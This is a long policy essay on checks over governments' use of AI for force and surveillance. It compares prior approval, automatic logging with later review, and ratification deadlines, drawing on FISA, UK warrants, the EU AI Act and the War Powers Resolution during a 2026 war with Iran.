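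In the United States, the War Powers Resolution lets a president act first and seek approval afterwards, and Congress often falls back on its control of spending. Senator Mark Kelly accused Trump of defying Congress by going to war with Iran, and House Democrats voted overwhelmingly against the annual defence bill in July because of that war. In early December Democrats were pressing for a ban on spending for offensive operations against Iran that would still allow self-defence, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). That distinction is sensible because a planned offensive leaves time for a vote. It would not settle every case, because a government can describe its own operation as defensive. Yoon called his drone flights a response to North Korea's balloons, so someone outside the government has to be able to reject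 a claim of self-defence.

### Approving each action

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, by a researcher who left the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets out terms that an AI company could adopt when dealing with governments. Under Standard 1, a detailed rule for single actions, the company would not supply AI for any system that selects and engages targets unless a human has appropriate control over "each specific engagement decision".

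The framework defines that control more tightly than the Pentagon defines human judgment. An identifiable and legally accountable person must weigh the nature of the target, the danger to noncombatants and the law of armed conflict, and reach an independent judgment. Someone must also be responsible for the whole deployment. A system fails the standard if it produces recommendations so quickly or in such numbers that nobody can properly evaluate them, even if a person technically approves each one. The company's reviewers would consider how many recommendations each person handles, how much time there is for each decision and how good the information is. The government would have to disclose its legal analysis, and a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance.

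Standard 1 does not restrict automated defences against incoming weapons, or cyber operations that foreseeably only disrupt or exploit data and networks, without a risk of physical harm. The cyber exception leaves a risk of escalation, because shutting down a rival's military network might provoke a war even if it injures nobody.

A more basic limit is that the standard covers whether an attack on a particular target is lawful, not whether the country may be at war. A conscientious officer could therefore approve every shot in an illegal invasion. She would also be in the same chain of command as the minister who ordered it, and might know no more about his motives than the head of South Korea's drone unit apparently knew about Yoon's.

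The company would place a much weaker check on itself than on the military. A seven-member Review Body would assess contracts but could not block them. If the chief executive rejected its findings, the override would appear in a yearly report to the company's AI staff, which could embarrass him.

A further clause would require systems covered by Standard 1 to run on the company's cloud, where it could monitor and suspend them. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the clause in Trump's June memorandum against suppliers disabling military AI. A company that insisted on this requirement would probably lose the Pentagon's business.

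Legislation could bind every supplier at once, and both chambers worked on it in 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill would require designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would put the directive's review process into law and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

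Kelly supplied part of this language. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) wrote in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that his amendment would stop the Pentagon from eliminating human involvement in lethal decisions. That is true only in a loose sense, because supervision and a means of intervening, like the "monitoring" in the new targeting doctrine, do not require anyone to approve an attack beforehand. The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Apart from the nuclear ban, the Senate draft is therefore weaker than Standard 1 as a form of prior approval.

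The House Armed Services Committee's version addresses an earlier stage, planning. It would have the Pentagon write rules for AI that supports or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force, including software that develops targets or matches weapons to them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that this would be a "big change". Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. He said AI might consider the same factors, but it would be almost impossible to see how it had reached its answer.

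The strike on the school in Minab shows why planning matters. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that old information led the Maven targeting system to select the building, which had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. If he is right, a careful officer checking the target against the same outdated database could have approved it. With a rule on how it prepares target lists, the military might have caught the mistake earlier.

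The House text would also require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. The Senate draft is much more detailed but does not specify whether the directive's waiver for urgent needs would remain.

Neither text is final. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators might release the combined defence package within days. The package's provisions on autonomous weapons were not yet public.

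### Gridlock and missing expertise

O'Keefe himself raises the most obvious objection, which is that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked and would have to judge complicated technology under his proposal. Members might approve systems they do not understand or, more likely, fail to approve anything.

He has a good answer on expertise. He would create a Congressional AI Research Office with permanent technical staff, security clearances and its own secure computers. The majority and minority parties would each have staff they trusted, with a few neutral experts shared between them. The office would run some tests and check the quality of everyone else's. Congress had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it stopped funding in 1995. Members would not need to understand every detail of a model if their staff could tell them that an agency had tested it badly.

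If Congress had its own office, it would also not have to rely on the executive branch's testers. The Senate draft gives an important role to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

His answer on gridlock is weaker because he doesn't explain how a divided legislature would reach a decision. He says instead, perhaps rightly, that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the soldiers' daily rations, that today's Congress still involves itself in major defence purchases, and that automating the executive without closer oversight would be disastrous. He concedes that better resources are unlikely to rouse Congress "from its current slumber".

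The 2026 defence bill shows how the problem arises. It passed the House by only 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Democrats opposed it over the war in Iran, that House Republicans arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification, and that a Senate motion to begin debate failed in July. None of these disputes was about the rules for AI, which had enough support that the Senate committee's Republican majority accepted text written mainly by Democrats. A request to approve one AI system could be delayed in the same way.

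An AI system would also be harder to approve than a nominee. The Senate can confirm an official by a simple majority, without the House. Under O'Keefe's proposal, both houses would have to approve a system, and an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Democrats won control of both houses in November, but they will have only about 56 senators, so either party could block any system it disliked.

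The harm from a deadlock in Congress depends on what the AI is for. If Congress cannot agree on software that chooses whom to prosecute, human prosecutors continue to decide and the public loses some efficiency. Soldiers may die, however, if the delay holds up a system that the armed forces need against an enemy's AI. The executive would then be tempted to call its deployments "tests", or to stretch the exemption for narrow AI until it covered nearly everything. A default ban therefore suits domestic surveillance better than defence. Legislative approval of a military operation is easier to justify when the government plans to strike first and has weeks to prepare.

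Congress shows some signs of wanting a larger role. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. However, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their committees' jurisdiction.

Congress would first have to enact the ban, and the president it would restrain could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The Democrats' new majorities are about 30 votes short of that in the House and 11 short in the Senate, so they would need either that many Republicans or a president willing to limit his own power.

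## The case for recording everything and reviewing it later

Some orders leave no time for prior approval. If a missile is four minutes away, a committee cannot meet, but a computer can write a log entry in a fraction of a second as an interceptor launches. People who favour after-the-fact review accept that unlawful escalation is a danger, but they prefer a remedy after the event to a general restriction before it. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, the law professor Adrian Vermeule lists this kind of argument among the standard ones against constitutional precautions.

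Recording is fast only when it is automatic. A minister who must type a reason before overriding an objection loses a minute or two, so a sensible rule would let him add the reason afterwards if he is responding to an attack.

Reviewers also know what happened after the decision, which approvers can only predict. In the hypothetical strike on the neighbour's radar station, the approver has to judge a forecast that the neighbour's fleet is about to attack, while a committee reading the file a month later knows whether the fleet went home without attacking.

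Such hindsight can be unfair, and the law of armed conflict generally judges commanders on what they knew at the time. In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway because he had honestly, though wrongly, expected Soviet troops to pursue him. The International Court of Justice is stricter with states, and held in the Oil Platforms case (2003) that force in self-defence must actually have been necessary, whatever the government believed. A reviewer therefore needs to know both what turned out to be true and what the minister knew at launch, which is very hard to establish without a record from that night.

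An approver usually sees one request at a time, while a reviewer can compare thousands of entries. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 targets and 50 of them are civilian buildings. Each mistake may look like bad luck to the officer handling it. A reviewer who sorts the log by data source might find that all 50 came from one database that nobody had updated for ten years. Kevin Baker suspects a similar fault behind the strike on the school in Minab. A reviewer could use the same method to find that one general accounts for most of the overrides.

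A record can also attach a name to each decision. In a large staff, everyone can claim to have only relayed someone else's decision, but a person who has signed an override will find that harder to claim.

Finally, logging is less vulnerable to gridlock. Under O'Keefe's proposal, both houses of Congress would have to agree on every system they approved, but they would have to agree only once to require a log. After that, a single committee, a judge or a later government could use the log.

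### Forethought's proposals

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, wants Congress to write much of this into law. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that governments will use powerful AI in military, intelligence and police work, where outsiders can see the least. Contracts often forbid the AI supplier to keep any data, so it cannot check how an agency uses its model. Legislatures often lack the access and staff to oversee that use.

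Under its proposals, agencies would have to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use, which would count as federal records. Software would automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, ideally a congressional committee or a body like the FISA court, which rules in secret on surveillance for foreign intelligence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would get more capacity to audit AI used for national security, and whistleblowers in secret programmes would find it easier to talk to Congress.

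If the logs count as federal records, US agencies may destroy them only under rules that the National Archives has approved, and destroying them wilfully and unlawfully is a crime. Otherwise, an agency might treat them like routine computer data and overwrite them after a few months. Journalists can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and Forethought suggests that campaigners systematically ask for usage logs. But agencies can withhold classified records, which would include most logs about the use of force. A separate statute covers the president's own records, so Congress would also have to decide what happens to logs kept in the White House.

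Automatic flags would make review much faster. Oversight committees often learn of a secret operation from a leak, months or years later. With a flag, they might hear about the radar strike while the drones were still in the air, though Forethought proposes only to notify them, not to give them a veto. The threshold for flagging would also have to be set carefully. If an agency's systems took 50,000 actions a day and the software flagged one per cent of them, the committee would receive 500 warnings a day and would soon stop reading them.

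Forethought also argues that AI systems should be far easier to audit than people, at least "in principle", because they write out their reasoning as they work and other AI systems can search that record for suspicious conduct. An officer's doubts leave no trace unless he mentions them to somebody, and by the time he testifies he may have forgotten or embellished them. If reviewers have kept the model and its inputs, they can also run the order again with one fact changed, which they cannot do with an officer. For instance, they might remove the minister's claim of an imminent attack and see whether the system still recommends a strike.

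This may not work in practice, though. The reasoning a model writes out is not always what produced its answer, and an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the system it reviews, especially if the same company built both. The tools are also immature. Forethought says people have begun trying to audit companies that use large amounts of AI labour, and it wants pilot projects before anyone adapts those methods to classified work.

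Forethought wants safeguards that do not greatly slow adoption, and logging fits that aim. In a footnote, it warns that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition. But it would not rely on records alone. For autonomous weapons, it also suggests geofencing, limits on how much force one person can command, and rules requiring several people to authorise a use, all of which apply before anyone fires. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, and a leader who succeeds will also control the reviewers.

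### One order in the log

Forethought does not specify what a comprehensive log should contain. *Decisions without deciders*, in The Space Review, says that logs record what happened but rarely what the system weighed, which alternatives it rejected or whose authority it acted on. It proposes recording the situation the system observed, how confident it was, the options and their scores, and the model version. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan would add the names of the people responsible at each stage and an account of how they balanced military advantage against harm to civilians.

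Applied to the radar strike, those suggestions might produce the following entry, in which every detail is invented.

| Field | Sample entry | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 21:14. The defence minister orders a drone strike on the radar station tonight | Who began this, and when? |
| Legal authority claimed | Self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter; a domestic law that lets the minister act without a vote if an attack is imminent | Could he lawfully give this order, if his facts were right? |
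| Facts relied on | Minister: the neighbour's fleet has sailed to attack. System: 14 ships at sea, matching an exercise announced in May; images three hours old; chance of attack within two days, 3% | Was the order reasonable on the information available? |
| Options considered | Strike the station, jam it, or put air defences on alert; the system ranks the alert first and the strike last | Was force necessary, and would something milder have worked? |
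| Model version | Planning model 6.2, with settings last changed on 3 March | Can reviewers repeat the test, and did anyone adjust the system beforehand? |
| Objection | 21:19. The order appears unlawful because the evidence does not show an imminent attack | Did the minister receive a warning, and what did it tell him? |
| Override | 21:31. The minister proceeds, under his own name. Reason: "intelligence the system has not seen" | Who is responsible, and is the reason true? |
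| Action | 22:05. Six drones take off. 22:47. Two of them fire | Did the force do what he ordered, and no more? |
| Effect | The station burns and five of its crew die. 23:20. The neighbour's navy returns fire | What harm followed, and had anyone predicted it? |

The facts and the confidence figure let a reviewer tell a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad information. The minister had good information, so he cannot blame the software. The domestic law he cites applies only if an attack is imminent, so the same facts also determine whether he had the power to act without a vote.

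The override is less conclusive, because a minister with no evidence might give the same reason in the table as one with a secret source. The committee can ask him for the report he relied on, and if no such report existed at 21:31, his reason was false. A stricter form would require him to enter the report's reference number.

Writing down the legal claim at the time also makes it harder to change later. Governments sometimes find a better justification once they see how other countries react. If the minister later says he was rescuing hostages, a reader of the record can point out that he did not mention hostages that evening.

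If the record omits the model version, reviewers may test the wrong software, because engineers retrain models and adjust their thresholds. Recording the version would also let reviewers see whether somebody had changed what counts as an imminent attack the day before a strike.

The system has to write each log entry as the event happens, and only the event's effect can be recorded later. The Space Review warns against asking a second model to explain a decision afterwards, because that produces "a plausible account rather than a true one". Protecting the entries from alteration is a separate engineering task.

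A full entry would also be dangerous to keep. An enemy who obtained it would learn how old the satellite images were and what the system could not detect, so only a few people with security clearances could read it, and a public court might never receive it.

The Pentagon could require such entries without waiting for Congress. Suppliers have little reason to build the feature unless it helps them win contracts. The Space Review suggests writing the requirement into calls for bids, scoring suppliers on it and making them demonstrate the feature before the department accepts a system.

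### What the rules require now

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act is the nearest thing to a general logging law. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must cover the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

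For other high-risk systems, the Act largely lets the supplier decide what the logs contain. It does not require them to record an objection or the reason for an override. Suppliers and users must generally keep the logs for at least six months, which is short for a political investigation. The Pyongyang case took 20 months to reach a first verdict.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Space Review mistakenly says that they took full effect on 2 August 2026.

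Even then, Article 12 will not apply to most of the state AI covered here. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act will therefore require a bank's loan-scoring software to be able to keep logs, but not an army's targeting software. If a government also uses a military system for ordinary policing, the Act can cover the police work.

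The GAO examined the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" guidelines in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* traces them to a May 2021 memo and a 2022 plan that divided the work into 64 efforts. The department's records showed that 29 of those efforts were unfinished in April 2026, and the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to sort out problems between departments did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

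Seven of the ten officials in the GAO's survey said somebody would monitor their projects, and the other three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six of the ten had identified operational risks, and four said none of their project's requirements matched the guidelines. Nine had at least begun to set up an oversight body. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the Pentagon by February 2026 and thought the true total was probably higher.

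Monitoring is also a weaker safeguard than the log in the table. An operator can watch a screen without storing anything, and a record of outputs may not show who gave an order or dismissed an objection. The guidelines are not binding in the way a regulation would be. KJZZ reported that Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, told NPR that they were in a memo and were "not a department instruction".

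The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to deal with its staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October. Review can also be slow. The GAO conducted its survey between June and August 2025 and published the results 14 months later. In the meantime the Pentagon had adopted a new AI strategy, under which responsible AI means using models free from suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses.

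### Presidents and their watchers after 2001

Supporters of review can point to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a period in which it seems to have worked. President George W. Bush's administration held prisoners without trial, used waterboarding and intercepted communications without warrants. *Power and Constraint* (2012), the Federation of American Scientists' review of Jack Goldsmith's book of the same name, summarises the conventional account, which is that oversight bodies were passive and officials acted with impunity.

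Under Bush, Goldsmith headed the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that the presidency became more accountable than ever, even as it became more powerful. He says congressional committees, government lawyers, courts and the media enforced thousands of constraints that the public barely noticed. He also credits campaign groups that sued and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments.

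Events give Goldsmith some support. The CIA's inspector general criticised its interrogation programme in a secret report in 2004. The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005. Six months later, in Hamdan v. Rumsfeld, the Supreme Court ruled against Bush's military commissions, the special courts he had created for terrorism suspects. The government had to change its policies, though no senior official went to prison over waterboarding. Goldsmith claims only that the long argument gave the resulting policies broad acceptance, not that they were the best possible.

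Neal Katyal, who had argued Hamdan's case before the Supreme Court, doubted that the new watchers could replace the older checks. In *Stochastic Constraint* (2013), he argues that the powers each side starts with strongly influence the powers it ends up with. If a president may act until somebody stops him, anyone who objects has to try to undo what he has already done. Goldsmith replied that a president who overreaches may end up with less power than he had before. The wiretapping partly supports Katyal, because in 2008 Congress authorised much of the surveillance, though under closer court supervision.

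Another critic, the human rights lawyer Baher Azmy, questions in *An insufficiently accountable presidency* whether the watchdog groups that Goldsmith praises have the capacity he credits them with. Harold Koh (2025) argues in *Concentration of Power in the Executive* that presidents have gathered still more power, making the country prone to "forever wars".

Goldsmith has become more pessimistic too. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, published in Executive Functions, the newsletter he writes with Bob Bauer, largely accepts the view that Trump has brought the inspectors under his control. In November 2026 Goldsmith warned there that Eric Ueland, Trump's nominee to run the GAO, could severely hamper the agency for 15 years. Forethought's plan would give the GAO more auditing to do.

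The period after 2001 is also an imperfect precedent for unlawful escalation. Detention and wiretapping went on for years, so a late ruling could still change them, but an attack that starts a war may be over in an hour. Prisoners at Guantánamo had lawyers and could sue, but American judges have been reluctant to rule on military strikes abroad. When the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory sued over the 1998 American missile attack that destroyed it, a federal appeals court in 2010 refused to decide whether the attack had been justified. A detailed log would not have changed the court's refusal, though a congressional committee could have used one.

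### Whether review comes too late

Later review cannot undo the destruction of the radar station or the neighbour's shelling, but supporters argue that it affects the minister's decision before the strike, because the minister expects it. Goldsmith made this point against Katyal, arguing that a president deciding whether to use force considers how Congress and the courts are likely to react. Vermeule describes a "sentinel effect", in which people do better work because they anticipate review.

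In the example, the effect would come between 21:19 and 21:31, when the minister has an objection on the screen and a box for his name. He might call a lawyer, wait for newer satellite images or put the air defences on alert. If he had known about the box all day, he might not have given the order. The argument works only if he believes somebody independent will read the entry while he can still face consequences for it. Evidence is needed to show whether officials behave this way.

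Vermeule also describes how two institutions might each rely on the other and both do worse. The minister might sign more easily because a committee will check his reasons later, and the committee might defer to him because he saw the intelligence that night.

Fear of review can also make an official too cautious. An officer who has seen colleagues questioned for firing may hesitate to fire at a real missile, and people may die as a result. The log should therefore record decisions not to fire, so that reviewers can question those too.

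## Acting first and seeking approval by a deadline

Prior approval can be too slow for responding to a sudden attack, and later review can come after a war has started. A ratification deadline is a compromise between the two. The government still has to justify the operation to an independent body, but it can do so while the operation is under way.

### Gross's defence of admitted lawbreaking

Much of the theory comes from *Chaos and Rules* (2003), which the law professor Oren Gross wrote in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gross thought constitutions offered two bad ways to handle a grave crisis. One was to keep the ordinary rules whatever happened, but frightened governments would then break them and lie about it. The other was to bend the rules, through special emergency laws or generous readings of old ones, but the bent rules would outlast the crisis.

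He proposed keeping the rule and letting officials break it openly. An official who believes the country is in extreme danger may act illegally for the public good, but she must fully disclose what she did and submit to the public's judgment. Voters might re-elect her after a campaign in which her conduct was a main issue, or the legislature might pass a law protecting her from lawsuits. She might instead be prosecuted or impeached. If the public decides nothing, she still faces the legal penalties.

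Gross would therefore keep an absolute ban on torture even though he expects the police to torture a suspect who knows where a bomb is hidden. The act might save thousands of lives and still be a wrong that somebody has to answer for. Because the officer cannot be sure of forgiveness, she has a reason not to break the rule unless she is convinced that she must.

His neatest example is Captain George Little of the US Navy. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's order also covered ships sailing from French ports, and Little seized a Danish ship that had left one. In 1804 the Supreme Court made him pay damages, ruling that a president's order could not legalise what Congress had not permitted. Congress later reimbursed him. Abraham Lincoln took a similar risk on a larger scale in 1861, when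 he told Congress that he had taken emergency measures "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify them. Congress ratified his military measures a month later.

Critics reply that this makes lawbreaking routine. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus has argued that officials who may step outside the law in an emergency are no longer governed by it. Each pardon also gives the next official reason to expect one. Gross himself supplies some evidence for this. People can sue individual federal officials for violating their constitutional rights, but he concedes that it has become "practically guaranteed" that the government will pay the bill. He also notes that the public and the other branches usually rally behind the executive in a crisis, so an official may win approval whether or not she deserves it.

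The model also depends on officials admitting what they have done. In October 2024, South Korea's defence minister vaguely denied the drone flights over Pyongyang. An AI system that automatically notified an outside body would at least stop a minister from deciding whether that body was told.

Gross sets no deadline for seeking approval, and under his model the act stays illegal unless somebody ratifies it. Legislatures have generally chosen instead to make the emergency act lawful for a short time, with conditions. Gross would say that such laws bend the rules, and he would expect them to expand.

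### Wiretaps that start before the warrant

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a special court, which now has eleven federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. To wiretap a suspected spy or terrorist inside the United States, the government must normally show one of these judges probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The judge works in secret and usually hears only the government's side, which is a weakness because the FBI's applications have contained errors.

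In an emergency, the attorney general can start a wiretap without an order if there is no time to get one and the facts would justify it. He must inform a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. The wiretap must end when it has produced the information sought, the judge refuses the order, or the seven days are up, whichever comes first.

If the court issues no order, the government cannot use the material in court or other official proceedings. It also needs Americans' consent to use or share what it learned about them, unless the attorney general finds a threat of death or serious injury. The court must generally notify any American named in the application, though a judge can postpone or waive this for good reason.

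Emergency use increased after 2001. Attorney General John Ashcroft told senators in March 2003 that the department had used the procedure more than 170 times in 2002, over three times the total for the previous 23 years. Congress also extended the deadline from 24 hours to 72 in 2001, and to seven days in 2008. This looks like the growth that Gross feared, although it was partly due to the length of the applications.

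The attorney general must tell congressional committees how many emergency wiretaps he has authorised and how many the court then refused, but the court's public statistics do not separate emergency applications from others. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications of all kinds, rejected 26 outright and 50 in part, and modified another 391. The modifications suggest that the judges do more than the small number of refusals implies.

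Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has a tighter version. Before an agency intercepts someone's messages or hacks a phone, a minister usually has to issue a warrant and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, has to approve it. In urgent cases the warrant takes effect at once, and a commissioner must rule on it by the end of the third working day after issue. Weekends and holidays do not count, so a warrant issued on the Thursday before Easter might go a full week without a ruling.

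If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the agency must stop as soon as it can. The commissioner can also order the agency to destroy what it collected or restrict how it uses it. What the agency did before the refusal remains lawful, and on this point the British scheme differs from Gross. Even an approved urgent warrant expires after the fifth working day unless a commissioner agrees to renew it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes yearly figures on warrants, and refusals are rare.

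Official guidance treats a case as urgent if there is an imminent threat to life or if the agency might miss a valuable chance to gather intelligence. A similar definition for military AI would be far too loose, because a general could argue that almost any surprise attack was a chance that would be missed by waiting for approval.

### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to stop presidents from fighting long wars on their own authority. A president who sends forces into current or imminent hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress authorises the fighting, he must end it within 60 days of the date the report arrived or was due, whichever is earlier. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

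| | FISA emergency wiretap | UK urgent warrant | War Powers Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | Attorney general | Usually a minister | President |
| Who decides | A judge of the FISA court | A Judicial Commissioner | Congress |
| Deadline | Seven days to apply | Third working day after issue | Report in 48 hours; authorisation within 60 days of it |
| If the answer is no | Wiretap stops; the law restricts use of the material | Warrant ends; commissioner can order destruction | President is supposed to withdraw the forces |
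| If nobody answers | Wiretap stops | Warrant runs out after the fifth working day | President is supposed to withdraw the forces |
| Published figures | All applications, without a separate count of emergencies | Yearly figures; few refusals | Votes are public |

The rule about silence matters most here because it spares Congress from having to act. Congress also gave itself the power to order the troops home by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in an immigration law, and most lawyers now doubt that such an order binds the president. The alternative is a joint resolution, which he can veto. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) points out that the Constitution requires a majority in Congress to start a war, but stopping one the president started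 now takes two-thirds of both houses.

The 60-day limit applies only to "hostilities", which the law does not define. The House committee that drafted the law wanted the word to include a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. The State Department told Congress in 1975 that the word meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire", and presidents have relied on that narrower reading ever since.

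Presidents have avoided the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit in two ways. Ronald Reagan's administration treated ten months of clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, each with its own report, so that none lasted 60 days. Just Security calls this "salami-slicing". Other administrations have denied that an operation amounted to hostilities. Barack Obama's did so over the bombing of Libya in 2011, arguing partly that Libyan forces could hardly hurt American ones.

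The second argument is dangerous because it applies so easily to AI. In November 2025 an anonymous official in Donald Trump's administration told The Washington Post that the law did not apply to its strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. The official said that drones carried out most of the strikes and that the boats' crews were too far away to endanger any American. On that reading, a president could order machines to attack another country for years without triggering the deadline for approval, as long as no American was in danger.

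### The limit meets the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump reported to Congress on 2 March, within the 48-hour limit. According to *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026), this made 1 May the last day for unauthorised hostilities. By then Congress had neither authorised the war nor ordered an end to it, though a House resolution to end the war had failed by 213 votes to 214 on 16 April.

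Trump neither withdrew forces nor claimed the extra 30 days. On 1 May he wrote to congressional leaders that no shots had been exchanged since a ceasefire on 7 April and that "the hostilities that began on February 28, 2026, have terminated". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told senators that a ceasefire could "pause or stop" the clock, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026).

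The facts fit this argument badly. The US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April it fired on an Iranian ship to disable its engine before Marines boarded it. On 4 May American forces destroyed six Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Anderson notes that earlier administrations had mostly used the argument for clashes they could plausibly call separate, whereas Trump was threatening to resume the same war at a moment's notice. Trump also made a broader argument, telling reporters on 1 May that he did not think the law's requirement for authorisation was constitutional, according to Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026).

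More strikes followed in June, and on 7 July the United States began another round after Iranian attacks on merchant ships. Trump's letter to Congress about it was dated 10 July, which seems to be a day late. In the letter, he listed earlier updates for military action that had begun on 9, 26 and 28 June, according to Al Wakeel News, which published most of the text in Arabic. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* reports that his administration regarded the letter as opening a new 60-day window. Even that window would have closed in early September, and Congress had still not authorised any of the military action.

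By then Congress had also directed Trump to remove American forces from the hostilities, with the Senate joining the House on 23 June, as Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*. Congress had passed similar joint resolutions over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, but Trump vetoed both. This time the two chambers used a concurrent resolution. The White House disputed its validity and Trump ignored it. The Senate then rejected further resolutions from the House, by 49 votes to 50 on 24 September and by 48 to 51 on 19 November, as Murray recounts in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. One Republican switched from yes in September to no in November because, he told CBS News, the measure was "just a statement from Congress" (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

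No court has intervened either. Judges have dismissed earlier lawsuits over the 60-day limit without deciding whether the president broke it, often because Congress as a whole had not opposed him or because the members who sued had no right to sue. Anderson thinks soldiers sent to the war would have a better claim, though few professional soldiers want to sue their employer. In July the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee proposed that the House itself sue, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'* (2026), a piece sympathetic to the idea.

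Still, the deadline has some effect. Anderson argued in May that presidents who adjust their operations and legal theories to appear compliant are under some restraint, and that the pressure on them grows as a war drags on. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, said she changed her vote on 30 April because the deadline was arriving. The June votes confirmed Anderson's forecast of growing resistance in Congress, but the July strikes showed that this resistance could achieve little without a veto-proof majority or control of the money. Democrats have therefore turned to limits on funding.

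### What a late refusal can undo

A judge who refuses to approve an emergency wiretap that has already begun can end most of the intrusion. The agency stops listening and cannot use the recordings as evidence, and in Britain a commissioner can order them destroyed. The remedy is incomplete, since an analyst cannot forget what she has heard and the target has lost some privacy for good. But the target is usually in much the same position as before, and may never have known about the wiretap.

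Congress has no such remedy for a bombing campaign. By early May the war had killed 13 American service members and thousands of people in Iran, according to Just Security. Congress could have prevented later deaths by refusing approval on day 60, but Iran would still have had to agree to stop shooting.

The delay can also change what the approver is deciding. A judge who reviews a wiretap after a week faces nearly the same case as on the first day, but a legislature that reviews a war after two months has to consider troops under fire, allies who have joined in and an enemy with new reasons to attack. Members who would have voted against starting the war may vote to continue it because withdrawal now looks dangerous.

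Some military uses of AI are more like the wiretap. If a system copies files from a foreign ministry's computers, or moves drones towards a border, a refusal three days later can still end the operation before anyone dies, though the other government may already have noticed, and that can't be undone. A deadline works best when an action continues over time and the state can reverse it, whereas for a single missile strike the deadline only sets the date of the review.

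### Permission that runs out by itself

Engineers could build the deadline into an AI system's software, so that it would apply even if a president disputed whether hostilities had ended. In the invented radar station case, the defence minister might sign an emergency permission that named the neighbour, listed the allowed actions and expired after 72 hours. The system would check the signature and the time before every action, much as a web browser checks whether a site's security certificate has expired.

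Signing the permission would automatically send it and the supporting record to a special court or a parliamentary committee. Only that body would hold the digital key needed to extend the permission. If the body refused or did not reply by the deadline, the system would begin no new attacks and would recall its drones. It could still shoot down incoming missiles under a standing approval.

This design would fix several faults in the War Powers Resolution. The first use of the system would start the clock, whether or not any soldier was in danger, so the administration's argument about the drug boats would fail. The government would not need to decide whether to disclose anything. And gridlock would end an operation, whereas it allowed the war with Iran to continue.

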